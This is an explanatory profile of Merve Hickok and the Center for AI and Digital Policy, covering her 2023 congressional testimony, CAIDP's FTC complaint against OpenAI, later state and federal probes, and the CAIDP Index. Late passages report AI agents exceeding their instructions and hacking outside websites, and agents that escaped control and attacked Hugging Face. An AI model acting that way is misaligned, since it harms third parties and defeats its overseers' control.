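# Merve Hickok and the Center for AI and Digital Policy: rights-based advocacy on AI

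## Hickok's path to AI policy and her 2023 testimony to Congress

Merve Hickok is an AI policy specialist and the president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit research and advocacy group in Washington. She argues that governments should regulate AI through laws that protect human rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law. She and CAIDP have made that argument in testimony to the US Congress, in a complaint to a federal regulator against OpenAI (the company that makes ChatGPT), in a yearly rating of countries' AI policies, and in campaigns for binding rules in Europe and the United States.

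Hickok came to AI policy from banking. In the early 2010s she ran the recruitment technology that Bank of America Merrill Lynch used outside the United States, in regions from Canada and Latin America to Europe and Asia. In an undated later interview, *AI governance is a function of trust*, she recalled that her colleagues were already discussing bias in both recruiters and hiring software. Seeing that flawed data and design choices could distort hiring, she wondered where else this was happening, and her answer was "everywhere". In *Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hickok (2023) told Congress that she left the corporate world because recruitment software could open up jobs but could also turn candidates away for reasons unrelated to the work. She later found similar problems in lending, mortgage valuation, tenant screening and online pricing.

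After leaving the bank, she founded AIethicist.org, a consulting and training company. She also teaches at the University of Michigan. Her School of Information faculty profile, *Merve Hickok*, lists consulting for senior executives and training for public and private organisations, so she advises some of the kinds of institution that she wants held legally accountable.

CAIDP educates, advises and advocates, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Artificial intelligence has the power to undermine human rights* (2023). It was then running semester-long policy clinics for researchers, officials and campaigners in more than 60 countries, and advising on a planned Council of Europe convention on AI. Foundations and individual donors support it. Its board includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Anu Bradford.

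Accounts of CAIDP's origin differ slightly. Hickok says in the interview that she co-founded it, while Carnegie Council's *Marc Rotenberg* names Rotenberg as founder. Rotenberg is an adjunct law professor who previously led the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. Sources also disagree about the founding year. The firm date is December 20, 2021, when the organisation obtained charitable status, according to CAIDP's *About the Center for AI and Digital Policy*.

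Hickok testified in March 2023 as chair and research director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, while Rotenberg was president. Her official biography for the hearing, *Merve Hickok*, gives that title in the heading but "Senior Research Director" in the text. By mid-April her university was introducing her as president and research director. She is now president of the board and policy director, and Rotenberg is executive director.

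### The rights-based approach in a hiring decision

A rights-based approach means judging and regulating AI by its effect on legally recognised rights, such as privacy, equal treatment and due process. Hickok started in hiring, which is a practical example of where this approach applies.

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications and uses software to rank them. The software was trained on the records of past hires, few of whom had long gaps in their employment. One well-qualified applicant spent a year recovering from an illness. The gap lowers her score, and the recruiter, who opens only the top hundred files, never sees hers. Nobody at the company intended to exclude people with disabilities, and they may never notice that it happened.

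The employer may consider the tool a success, since the hundred top-ranked people may all be good candidates. A rights-based evaluation starts with the woman whose file no one opened. US employment law gives her a right to equal treatment regardless of disability, so the evaluation would examine whether the ranking violated that right and whether she could find out.

To contest the result, the applicant would first have to learn that software had scored her. She would then need algorithmic transparency, meaning access to the factors and logic behind the decision, to tell whether the gap had counted against her. Her own file would not show whether the tool treats some groups of applicants differently from others. Someone other than the developer would have to check that, which is what advocates mean by independent assessment. She would also need a manager, regulator or court with the power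 to reverse the outcome. Hickok has urged people to use existing regulators. In the 2023 university profile, she named the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination, among five federal bodies that take complaints, but an applicant who cannot learn why she was rejected has little to put in a complaint.

CAIDP draws its standards from three international texts, none of them binding:

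- The OECD AI Principles, which the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in 2019, call for trustworthy AI centred on human beings. The United States led the effort to write them, and by Hickok's count more than 50 countries had endorsed them by 2023.
- The Universal Guidelines for AI are a civil-society statement from 2018 that Rotenberg helped to draft. According to InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI and Digital Policy*, their 12 points include a right to have a human make the decision and a duty to keep unfair bias out of AI systems.
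- The UNESCO Recommendation of 2021 is a global agreement on the ethics of AI. Hickok put the number of countries behind it at almost two hundred.

The rejected applicant could not sue under any of these. In 2023, Hickok believed that policymakers had already settled on fairness, accountability and transparency as goals, and that the remaining challenge was implementation.

### The hearing of March 8, 2023

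She made that case to Congress a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, at a House Oversight subcommittee hearing on whether the country was ready for a "tech revolution". The transcript, *Advances in AI* (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, 2023), begins with a statement by the chair, the South Carolina Republican Nancy Mace, who then disclosed that ChatGPT had written it. The witnesses were Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive; Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Scott Crowder of IBM, who spoke mostly about quantum computing; and Hickok, the witness for the Democratic minority.

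Hickok answered "no" to the hearing's question. She said the country lacked the guardrails, laws, public education and government expertise to manage such rapid change. Her main reason was that AI systems were producing results that nobody could assess or replicate, while reproducing the biases of their data and developers. As examples, she cited people with disabilities losing out in hiring, inaccurate health predictions for patients of color, lower credit offers to women, and arrests of innocent people after faulty facial recognition. She said generative systems, which produce text, images and sound, would add to human creativity but would also be used for fraud, blackmail and propaganda.

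Hickok's written statement gives no references for the list of biased decisions. She cited a Pew Research Center survey for her claim that Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, but her footnote quotes a more mixed finding, that 45 percent of adults felt equally concerned and excited.

She asked the subcommittee for more congressional hearings, including testimony from people affected by AI. She also asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how federal agencies operate, to move ahead with long-delayed rules on the agencies' own use of AI. She wanted the government to hire and train people from many disciplines, and the wider workforce to learn what AI can and cannot safely do. She said research capacity should spread beyond a handful of companies, campuses and labs. She urged Congress to pass legislation, arguing that both parties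 had already accepted its principles. A 2020 executive order under President Trump and the Biden White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had each called for AI that respects civil rights.

In her written statement, she went further and warned that AI could "amplify risk to a catastrophic scale", so that waiting for harm to appear might be too late. She cited a letter to *The New York Times* that she and Rotenberg had signed two days earlier. She also asked Congress to hear from technical experts who had urged it to create an Algorithmic Safety Bureau to assess untested systems. Some press coverage treated the bureau as her own proposal, though she had attributed it to those experts. She endorsed a plan by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, for an agency to study AI, calling it "a good starting point". She complained that the United States spent more than any other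 country on research and public procurement without demanding algorithmic accountability from the firms that received the money.

The fullest exchange on rights was with Representative Jimmy Gomez, also a California Democrat. He recalled a test in which facial recognition had matched about 28 members of Congress, apparently including him, with people who had committed crimes. He asked what Congress could do about racial bias.

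Hickok replied that the danger would grow as systems became connected, because one system's erroneous decision would become another's input. She said people could be completely locked out of resources and opportunities. For example, a mistaken fraud flag might lower a person's credit score, a landlord's screening software might reject the person because of that score, and an employer's software might then count the unstable address against them. Each later system could be working exactly as designed. The person would face a string of refusals with no obvious common cause, and correcting the last one would leave the original mistake in place. Hickok was describing a future risk and offered no documented case of such a chain.

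Madry had given the subcommittee another reason to expect linked failures. He explained that a few companies build large models at great expense, and many others build products on them, such as résumé-screening tools. A defect in one model could therefore appear in many firms' products at once. An applicant rejected by one employer might then meet the same defect at the next, even if the two employers never exchanged data.

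When Gomez asked whether it was too late for guardrails, Hickok answered, "It is not at all." CAIDP's law students had asked her organisation the same question the week before, and she replied that people, organisations and lawmakers still held the power.

Schmidt saw the situation very differently, as a close race with China over AI. He argued that American companies carried American values abroad, so the government should fund basic research, bring in skilled immigrants and let firms compete. Lawmakers could then "work on the edges where you have misuse". But he too wanted some transparency, and said online platforms should have to publish how their algorithms work and then be held to what they published.

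He and Hickok differ mainly on where the harm lies. If misuse by bad actors is the main problem, limited corrections are reasonable. In Hickok's examples, however, the harm comes from lenders and employers using the product for its ordinary purpose. She also disputed the idea that safeguards would make the country lose its lead. She argued that adoption and investment would suffer without public trust, and that American leadership meant more than a race with China. Neither witness brought much evidence on whether rules slow or encourage innovation, and the hearing did not settle the question.

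Madry's view was closer to Hickok's. He said he strongly believed in regulation but feared that Congress would rush it, and that even rushed rules might come too late because the technology was moving so fast. He said officials should begin by asking companies what their algorithms are for, why they chose those objectives, and how anyone will know whether they have met them. Officials can start doing this immediately, but companies can decline to answer, or answer vaguely, unless a law compels them. Gerry Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he "wouldn't bet the farm" on rapid federal regulation, given Congress's record with social media. Madry replied that this was his worry too.

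At the close of the hearing, Mace said she did not think the country was ready either. Connolly credited Hickok and Madry with showing the need for "guidelines and guideposts", according to remarks quoted on CAIDP's page about the hearing. CAIDP took this as agreement with Hickok's assessment. The lawmakers did agree with her about the problem, but neither committed to her proposed solutions.

### What became of the requests

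Hickok's request to OMB fared best. Congress had ordered guidance on federal use of AI in the AI in Government Act of 2020, and Hickok had good grounds for calling the guidance overdue. Stanford HAI's *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025) cites earlier assessments that found weak and inconsistent implementation of that act and of two executive orders on AI. OMB published a draft on November 1, 2023, almost eight months after the hearing, and took public comments until December 5, which addressed her complaint that the public had had no chance to comment on proposed rules. It issued the final memorandum on March 28, 2024.

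OMB told agencies to follow minimum practices wherever their AI affected people's rights or safety. EPIC's *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024) reported that these included an impact assessment before deployment and notice to people whom a system had harmed. The practices would have given a federal job applicant in the position of the woman with the gap in her record some of what she needed. Hickok's testimony was one of several influences on the guidance, and her share of the credit is unclear. The 2020 law already required guidance, President Biden had ordered it again in October 2023, and EPIC had campaigned for the same practices.

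The rules then survived a change of president, at least on paper. Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and OMB replaced the memorandum in April. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found more continuity than change. OMB merged the categories of rights-affecting and safety-affecting AI into one, "high-impact AI", and kept the requirements for testing, impact assessment, monitoring and human intervention. It dropped some listed uses, including copying a person's likeness without consent, and gave agencies until April 2026 to comply. Oversight stayed with each agency's chief AI officer and governance board, rather than moving to a separate agency as Lieu had proposed.

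An agency's duties depend on whether it classes an AI system as high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for the federal government, told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants would usually fall outside that category, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported. OMB's policy presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as "a principal basis" for an employment decision. OPM reasoned that AI is generally not a principal basis when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, because the official's own review then justifies the decision. OPM's chief information officer said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

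Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, welcomed the clearer instructions but called the treatment of applicant evaluations the "most striking example" of a loophole he had seen before. A tool can summarise candidates, recommend some of them, and strongly influence who gets the job without triggering any of the safeguards. His objection is strong, because OPM's reasoning works only for applicants whose files an official reads. If the official reads only those near the top of a ranking, nobody has independently reviewed the rest, and for them the software looks very much like the principal basis of the decision. An agency that has already decided its tool is not high-impact has no duty under OMB's policy to run the assessment that would reveal this.

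Privacy is another gap. According to Setty's *GAO Says OMB Should Give More AI Privacy Guidance* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, called on OMB in March 2026 to do more about the privacy risks of government AI.

Hickok's request for legislation has gone less well. In November 2026, Daniel Castro wrote in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* that Congress still had to choose between two possible alliances. One, of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans, would curb the large technology companies and slow AI development. The other, of pragmatists from both parties, would speed up adoption and strengthen American leadership. Hickok had hoped in 2023 that the parties would agree on civil rights and public trust, but Castro puts neither at the centre of either alliance.

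Her position has changed slightly since the hearing, mostly in emphasis. In the later interview, which lists her as president and policy director, she complained that since 2023 the public had focused too much on language models and too little on the older systems still used to decide on credit, job screening and access to housing. She still put transparency and trust first, and she feared that talk of an AI race would shift money from uses that benefit society to military and cyber projects.

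She now sounded more selective about new laws than in 2023, when she told Congress that the country lacked the laws it needed. She stressed that American civil rights and consumer protection law already covers AI, and that legislators need not repeat it. She said they should look for the gaps, such as deepfakes, transparency and human oversight, and be "more surgical and precise" in filling them. This was a narrower request rather than a reversal, since she had been sending people to the existing regulators as early as April 2023. She made it partly on behalf of business, saying that uncertainty about the rules holds back investment and that smaller firms, unlike large ones, cannot treat fines as a cost of doing business.

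## The 2023 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission against OpenAI

On March 30, 2023, three weeks after the hearing, CAIDP asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection and competition agency, to investigate OpenAI and halt further releases of GPT, the family of language models behind ChatGPT. The complaint tested whether existing American law already covers AI. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, so CAIDP could file without a new AI law if the agency was willing to apply Section 5 to OpenAI.

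Anyone may ask the FTC to investigate a company, and the agency need not act or even reply. A complainant does not become a party to a case, as a plaintiff in court would. If the staff investigate and the commissioners find "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, they can bring a case before an administrative judge or in court. The outcome can also affect the company's technology. On its page about the case, *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023), CAIDP pointed to settlements from 2021 and 2022 in which the FTC made companies delete algorithms along with customer data.

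Rotenberg had also filed an FTC complaint in 2019 about HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. Such complaints can remain pending for years. A week after the OpenAI filing, CAIDP wrote that the FTC had "failed to act on several pending complaints" about commercial AI.

### The charges against GPT-4

CAIDP's complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), is 46 pages long. Rotenberg signed it as general counsel and Hickok as research director. Nidhi Sinha, Grace Thomson, Isabela Parisio and Christabel Randolph also signed. The complaint quotes Hickok's testimony to Congress, but the signatories did not say who wrote which part.

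CAIDP filed the complaint about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and took much of its evidence from the system card OpenAI had published with the model. A system card describes the risks a developer found in testing and what it did about them. CAIDP based charges on OpenAI's admissions in the card and added material from other sources.

| Charge | What OpenAI had disclosed | What CAIDP added |
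|---|---|---|
| Bias | GPT-4 could reproduce demeaning associations about marginalised groups | Research on how models absorb such views from large web datasets |
| Children's safety | No detail of any checks for children | A senator's letter about a chatbot that advised a supposed 13-year-old on lying to her parents |
| Cybersecurity | GPT-4 could help draft phishing emails and explain some software vulnerabilities | Warnings about fraud from Europol, the EU police agency, and a security firm's report that criminals were already using OpenAI's tools |
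| Deception | GPT-4 made up facts, often more convincingly than earlier models | Experts who doubted OpenAI's published exam results |
| Privacy | GPT-4, combined with outside data, could help someone identify private individuals | A fault that showed users' chat histories to other users |
| Secrecy | Nothing about the model's size, training data or methods | Researchers who said they could not predict harms without this information |
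| Public safety | More powerful models may plan ahead and seek power, and competition may lower safety standards | Microsoft's dismissal of its ethics and society team |

Quoting OpenAI's own system card was a sensible method for a small organisation with no access to the company's internal tests, and OpenAI could hardly dispute its own findings. The signatories wrote twice that the company had released GPT-4 "with full knowledge of these risks". But a system card lists things a model might do, whereas Section 5 requires a practice that injures or misleads consumers, or is likely to. Some of the quoted passages do not describe the product on sale. For example, OpenAI had written that GPT-4 could give more detailed guidance on illegal activities "without safety mitigations", meaning before the company added its safeguards.

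The outside evidence was uneven. The chatbot in the senator's letter was My AI, which Snapchat ran using OpenAI's technology. BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, mostly raised questions about what could go wrong if banks and insurers adopted ChatGPT. CAIDP named no consumer who had lost money or been harmed because of GPT-4.

The complaint's privacy charge had a firmer basis, because ChatGPT had shown people's chat histories to strangers, which led OpenAI to suspend the history feature. The FTC is used to handling data leaks, but CAIDP gave the leak two short paragraphs and spent more space on the EU's data protection law, which the FTC does not enforce.

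### One wrong answer under the two legal tests

Suppose a man breaks his leg on holiday and asks ChatGPT how long he has to claim on his travel insurance. The chatbot answers, without hedging, that he has a year, but his policy allows 90 days. He claims in the fifth month and loses $9,000.

A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Losing $9,000 is a substantial injury. Whether the man could reasonably have avoided it is less clear, since he could have looked up the deadline in his policy. The most useful evidence for CAIDP is OpenAI's observation that false answers become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful. People who get good answers on subjects they know begin to trust the model on subjects they don't. The man may not have checked his policy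 because the model's earlier answers had all been right.

The FTC would also weigh the benefits of the whole practice of selling the chatbot, including all its useful answers, and OpenAI would probably win if the only alternative were no chatbot at all. A fairer comparison would be with a ChatGPT that told people to check their policy whenever they asked about a deadline. If that safeguard were cheap and effective, the chatbot's benefits would not justify omitting the safeguard. CAIDP did not make this comparison. Its legal analysis sets out the tests but does not apply them to any particular harm.

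A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a material point, usually one that affects the person's choices about the product. CAIDP argued that the FTC should understand a chatbot's "hallucinations" as deception, and cited a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind that used "deception" to mean causing a false belief in a user. The answer certainly misled the man, but Section 5 deals with how a business treats its customers, and OpenAI never promised that every answer would be right. A false answer does not by itself mean that OpenAI deceived him, just as a bookshop does not deceive its customers whenever one of its books contains an error.

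A chatbot differs from a bookshop, however, because OpenAI trained the model, put it into conversational form, and told the public that ChatGPT could "admit its mistakes" and "challenge incorrect premises". Since the FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, it could treat the way OpenAI presented the product as the misleading practice, and the false deadline as evidence of the effect. That charge is narrower than CAIDP's and would require proof of what OpenAI had led people to expect.

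CAIDP's complaint contained a better example of a seller's claim, GPT-4's exam scores, but gave it only one paragraph. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had suggested that OpenAI may have tested GPT-4 on questions that were already in its training data, which would make the scores misleading. A month before the complaint, the FTC had called false or unsupported claims about AI products its "bread and butter".

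OpenAI's published warnings make the deception charge harder to prove. The company had told users that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". It also required businesses to add a disclaimer if they used its models to give the public medical, financial or legal help. CAIDP called it "unconscionable" to sell a product with so many known risks and then disclaim responsibility. It quoted FTC guidance that merely warning customers is "hardly sufficient", but that guidance was about deterring bad actors, not protecting honest users like the man with the broken leg from mistakes.

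CAIDP could have replied that a general warning does not tell customers which answers are wrong, so they would have to check every answer and would gain little by asking. Few customers read a system card anyway. The warnings may even support CAIDP's unfairness charge, because they show that OpenAI could foresee the injury.

If a company's candid list of risks becomes the main evidence for a complaint against it, its lawyers will want the next list to be shorter. This was awkward for CAIDP, whose complaint also accused OpenAI of secrecy. CAIDP proposed independent assessment so that the public would not have to rely on what developers chose to disclose.

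CAIDP also argued that the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Guidelines for AI are "established public policies", a term from the FTC Act. It wrote that the FTC "is expected to" consider such policies when it decides whether a practice is unfair. Congress wrote only that the FTC "may" consider them, and barred it from using them as a primary basis for the decision. CAIDP quoted that limit only in a footnote.

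It is doubtful that both the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Guidelines qualify as established public policy. In a 1980 statement on unfairness, the FTC said it would look for public policy in formal sources such as statutes and court decisions. The OECD AI Principles have some claim because the US government endorsed them, but the Universal Guidelines have very little. CAIDP cited the support of more than 300 experts and 70 organisations, but such support does not make a text public policy, and Rotenberg had helped to draft the guidelines. Congress did allow the FTC to weigh established policies alongside other evidence. The two texts could add a little to a case that already had proof of injury, but CAIDP had not yet supplied that proof.

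### The request for a pause

CAIDP asked the FTC to find that the release of GPT-4 violated Section 5, and to take these steps:

- halt further commercial deployment of GPT by OpenAI;
- require independent assessment of GPT products before future deployment and throughout their life;
- require OpenAI to comply with the FTC's guidance on AI before any further deployment;
- set up a public system for reporting incidents involving GPT-4, similar to the FTC's system for consumer fraud;
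- begin a rulemaking to set baseline standards for generative AI products.

Incident reporting and independent assessment fit the evidence well, since nobody outside OpenAI could measure how often GPT-4 caused harm. The halt is harder to justify on the same evidence. A company that leaks chat histories should fix the fault and improve its security, and one that makes a misleading claim should correct it, but neither problem obviously requires the company to stop releasing its products.

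On March 20, Hickok and Rotenberg announced the complaint in a public letter, in which they asked the FTC to "hit the pause button" so that institutions and laws could catch up. They said they favoured growth and innovation, but warned of "catastrophic outcomes" and wrote that people must assert agency over technology "before we lose control". Hickok had raised catastrophic risk in her written statement to Congress, but in the letter she and Rotenberg made it a main reason for stopping new releases.

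The signatories conceded in the complaint that existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, lies outside the FTC's legal authority. They still devoted three paragraphs to the warnings of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on CAIDP's board.

The day before the filing, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published a letter calling for a pause. CAIDP told the FTC that this was "precisely the focus" of its complaint, but the two requests differed. The institute wanted all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while CAIDP wanted the FTC to stop OpenAI's commercial releases until safeguards were in place. Rotenberg, but not Hickok, was among the first 25 signatories of the institute's letter. More than 1,000 people had signed by the time of the complaint, and it is unclear whether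 Hickok was one of them.

### The FTC investigation and CAIDP's claim of influence

The FTC did not respond for weeks. On May 18, Randolph told the commissioners at a public meeting that CAIDP had not even received an acknowledgement. On July 10, CAIDP filed a supplement that described investigations of OpenAI in other countries, including Italy, Canada and Japan, and added concerns about democracy.

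Three days later, *The Washington Post* reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand, and published a leaked copy. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*, described such a demand as a sort of subpoena that comes before any litigation. Another firm, Akin Gump, wrote in *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023) that the agency was examining OpenAI's privacy and data security practices and looking for deceptive practices that could harm consumers, "including reputational harm".

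CAIDP announced that the FTC had acted "following" its complaint, and that the demand "closely traces" the issues it had raised. The two did overlap. By CAIDP's account, the FTC asked about bias, personal data, consumer complaints and output filtering. But CAIDP had based much of its complaint on the FTC's published guidance about AI, so the FTC might well have asked about the same subjects without it. The FTC also asked about reputational harm, which can arise when a chatbot makes false statements about real people, and which barely appears in the March complaint.

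The timing is weak evidence too. FTC lawyers are unlikely to have written a detailed demand in three days, so the July supplement probably did not prompt it, although the March complaint may have. The law firm Rothwell Figg pointed out in *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI* that the demand also followed several class actions over privacy and intellectual property in the previous month. There is no proof that CAIDP's request caused the FTC to open its investigation.

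The investigation did give some support to CAIDP's view of false answers. Hamilton (2023) reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* that the agency was examining whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law by publishing false information. FTC staff evidently thought the theory worth pursuing, though a demand for information does not establish a violation.

In November 2023, CAIDP filed a 37-page second supplement and urged the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, to move the investigation forward and order safeguards. CAIDP has also complained to the FTC about the video-meeting company Zoom. EPIC, Rotenberg's former organisation, filed a separate complaint about OpenAI, *In re OpenAI*, in October 2024.

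The status of the 2023 investigation is unclear as of late 2026. CAIDP's page on the case ends in November 2023 and records no charges, settlement or formal closure. OpenAI has continued to release new models, so CAIDP did not get the halt it asked for.

### Later inquiries into OpenAI

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for children and teenagers. The orders were part of an industry study, which the FTC can conduct without suspecting any company of breaking the law.

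A year later, the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The companies had disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites. CBS News reported that the FTC opened the investigation in the summer of 2026, which suggests that it is separate from the 2023 one (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*).

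On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. By October 26, the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). CAIDP had raised several of these subjects in 2023, but the recent hacks are enough to explain the FTC's interest.

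State attorneys general have been acting separately. In June 2026, a coalition was seeking information from OpenAI on a wide range of topics, and the company said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI the same month. Eight more states filed coordinated suits on October 14, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it had built protections for young users that many competitors lack, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Texas also sued that month and named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reported.

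The eight states avoid the hardest part of CAIDP's deception charge. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, their core allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. They can therefore argue that the company's own claims were deceptive, without having to treat each false answer as a deceptive act. They seem to have borrowed more from earlier litigation against Meta than from CAIDP. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that many of the accusations resemble the states' claims in that case.

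Florida's request is closer to the remedies CAIDP sought. In September 2026, its attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

California's suit concerns the kind of loss of control that worried Hickok and Rotenberg in their letter, though on a far smaller scale than a threat to humanity. In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control over such tests, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The state is suing under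 its general law on unfair business practices and its public nuisance law. If the court accepts the argument, state officials will be able to act on some failures of control without waiting for a law written for AI.

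## The index that rates countries on AI and democratic values

Since December 2020, CAIDP has rated governments around the world in an annual report, *AI and Democratic Values*, also called the CAIDP Index. CAIDP researchers write a chapter on each country's AI policies, answer the same 12 questions about every country, and convert the answers into a score out of 12. They leave out patents, investment and jobs, which many other AI rankings count.

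Rotenberg started the Index at the Michael Dukakis Institute in Boston, where CAIDP was first based. In the preface to the first edition, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (CAIDP, 2020), he traced the idea to a survey of privacy laws that a few advocates had begun almost 30 years earlier. That survey grew from a couple of dozen stapled pages to more than 1,100, too many for the printer to bind in one volume.

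The Index has also grown. The first edition covered 30 countries, namely the 25 largest economies and five others that CAIDP considered influential. Later editions covered 50, 75 and 80. The sixth edition, released in April 2026, covers 90 countries in 1,739 pages (Rotenberg, 2026, *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*).

Hickok was one of 23 people on the research team for the first edition, which Rotenberg edited. When the second came out in 2022, she said as CAIDP's chair that there were "reasons for optimism and reasons for concern" (Boston Global Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index 2021*, 2022). Karine Caunes was editor-in-chief of the third, according to CAIDP's *Updated AI Index Ranks Policies and Practices in 75 Countries* (2023). April Yoder, a historian at the University of New Haven, edited the 2025 and 2026 editions. The programme for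 the 2026 launch, CAIDP's *AI and Democratic Values Roundtable* (2026), lists Hickok as giving the welcome and Yoder as presenting the findings with two colleagues. Since the first edition, Hickok's part in the Index has mainly been to lead and represent CAIDP, which publishes it.

Most of the researchers come from CAIDP's policy clinics. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) credits more than 1,000 clinic participants from over 120 countries, and the 2026 edition had 1,483 contributors. The clinics give a small Washington group access to people who know the local language and politics. But they learned the subject from CAIDP, and Rotenberg describes them as shaping AI policy in their home countries, so some may be rating governments they are also trying to influence.

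### The 12 metrics and the American score

CAIDP gives one point for "yes", half a point for "partly" and nothing for "no". It weights all the metrics equally and sorts the totals into five tiers (Puerta Pereira, 2025, *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes*). The table lists the 2025 metrics beside CAIDP's 2020 answers for the United States. Metrics 10 and 11 were different in 2020, and metric 12 covered fewer resolutions.

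| Metric in the 2025 edition | United States in 2020 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Endorsed the OECD AI Principles | Yes | 1 |
| 2. Implementing the OECD AI Principles | Partly | 0.5 |
| 3. Endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights | Yes | 1 |
| 4. Implementing the Universal Declaration | Yes | 1 |
| 5. Meaningful public participation in making national AI policy | Partly | 0.5 |
| 6. AI policy documents readily available to the public | Yes | 1 |
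| 7. Independent oversight of AI | Partly | 0.5 |
| 8. Fairness, accountability, transparency, rule of law and fundamental rights as goals of national AI policy | Yes | 1 |
| 9. A legal right to algorithmic transparency | Partly | 0.5 |
| 10. Endorsed the AI Treaty (in 2020: supported the Universal Guidelines for AI) | Partly | 0.5 |
| 11. Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation (in 2020: supported the Social Contract for the Age of AI) | No | 0 |
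| 12. Endorsed resolutions on AI by the Global Privacy Assembly, the international body of privacy regulators | No | 0 |
| **Total** | | **7.5** |

The chapter on the United States suggests that CAIDP withheld some points because the country had no federal agency to protect privacy and the National Security Commission on AI had tried to keep its deliberations secret until a federal court ordered it to open its records and meetings.

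The United States scored 7.5 points, which put it in Tier III. Germany was alone in Tier I with 10.5. Scores ran from 8.5 to 9.5 in Tier II, 6 to 7.5 in Tier III, 5 to 5.5 in Tier IV, and 2.5 to 3.5 in Tier V. Some of the gaps between tiers are so small that an arithmetic error can move a country. Russia's printed answers for 2020 add up to 6, which would have put it in Tier III, but CAIDP gave its total as 5 and placed it in Tier IV. Italy's answers add up to 9.5 rather than the printed 9, though that would not have changed its tier.

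In 2026 CAIDP placed Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Tier I, and moved the United States down to Tier III. Rotenberg blamed the Trump administration for revoking Biden's executive order on AI, leaving 66 international organisations, ending AI safety research programmes at federal agencies, and rolling back algorithmic accountability requirements.

Two months before the release, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) wrote in *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on 'Domination'* that in five years of publishing the Index they had not seen a sharper reversal in any country's AI strategy. They objected in particular to the American withdrawal from UNESCO and the White House's attempt to override state AI laws.

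Rotenberg did not match these reasons to individual metrics, but some are more likely than others to have lowered the score. The United States had not renounced the OECD AI Principles, and Rotenberg still counted it among the signatories of the AI Treaty, so on a strict reading of the endorsement metrics it would keep those points. Leaving UNESCO bears on metric 11, and abandoning Biden's policy could affect metrics 2, 7 and 8. If two answers changed from "yes" to "partly", the country would lose one point, which in 2020 was the gap between the lowest score in Tier II and the highest in Tier III.

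OMB kept most of its rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, which is some evidence against a steep decline. Whitford (2026) suggested in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* that state laws may also have supported the country's standing.

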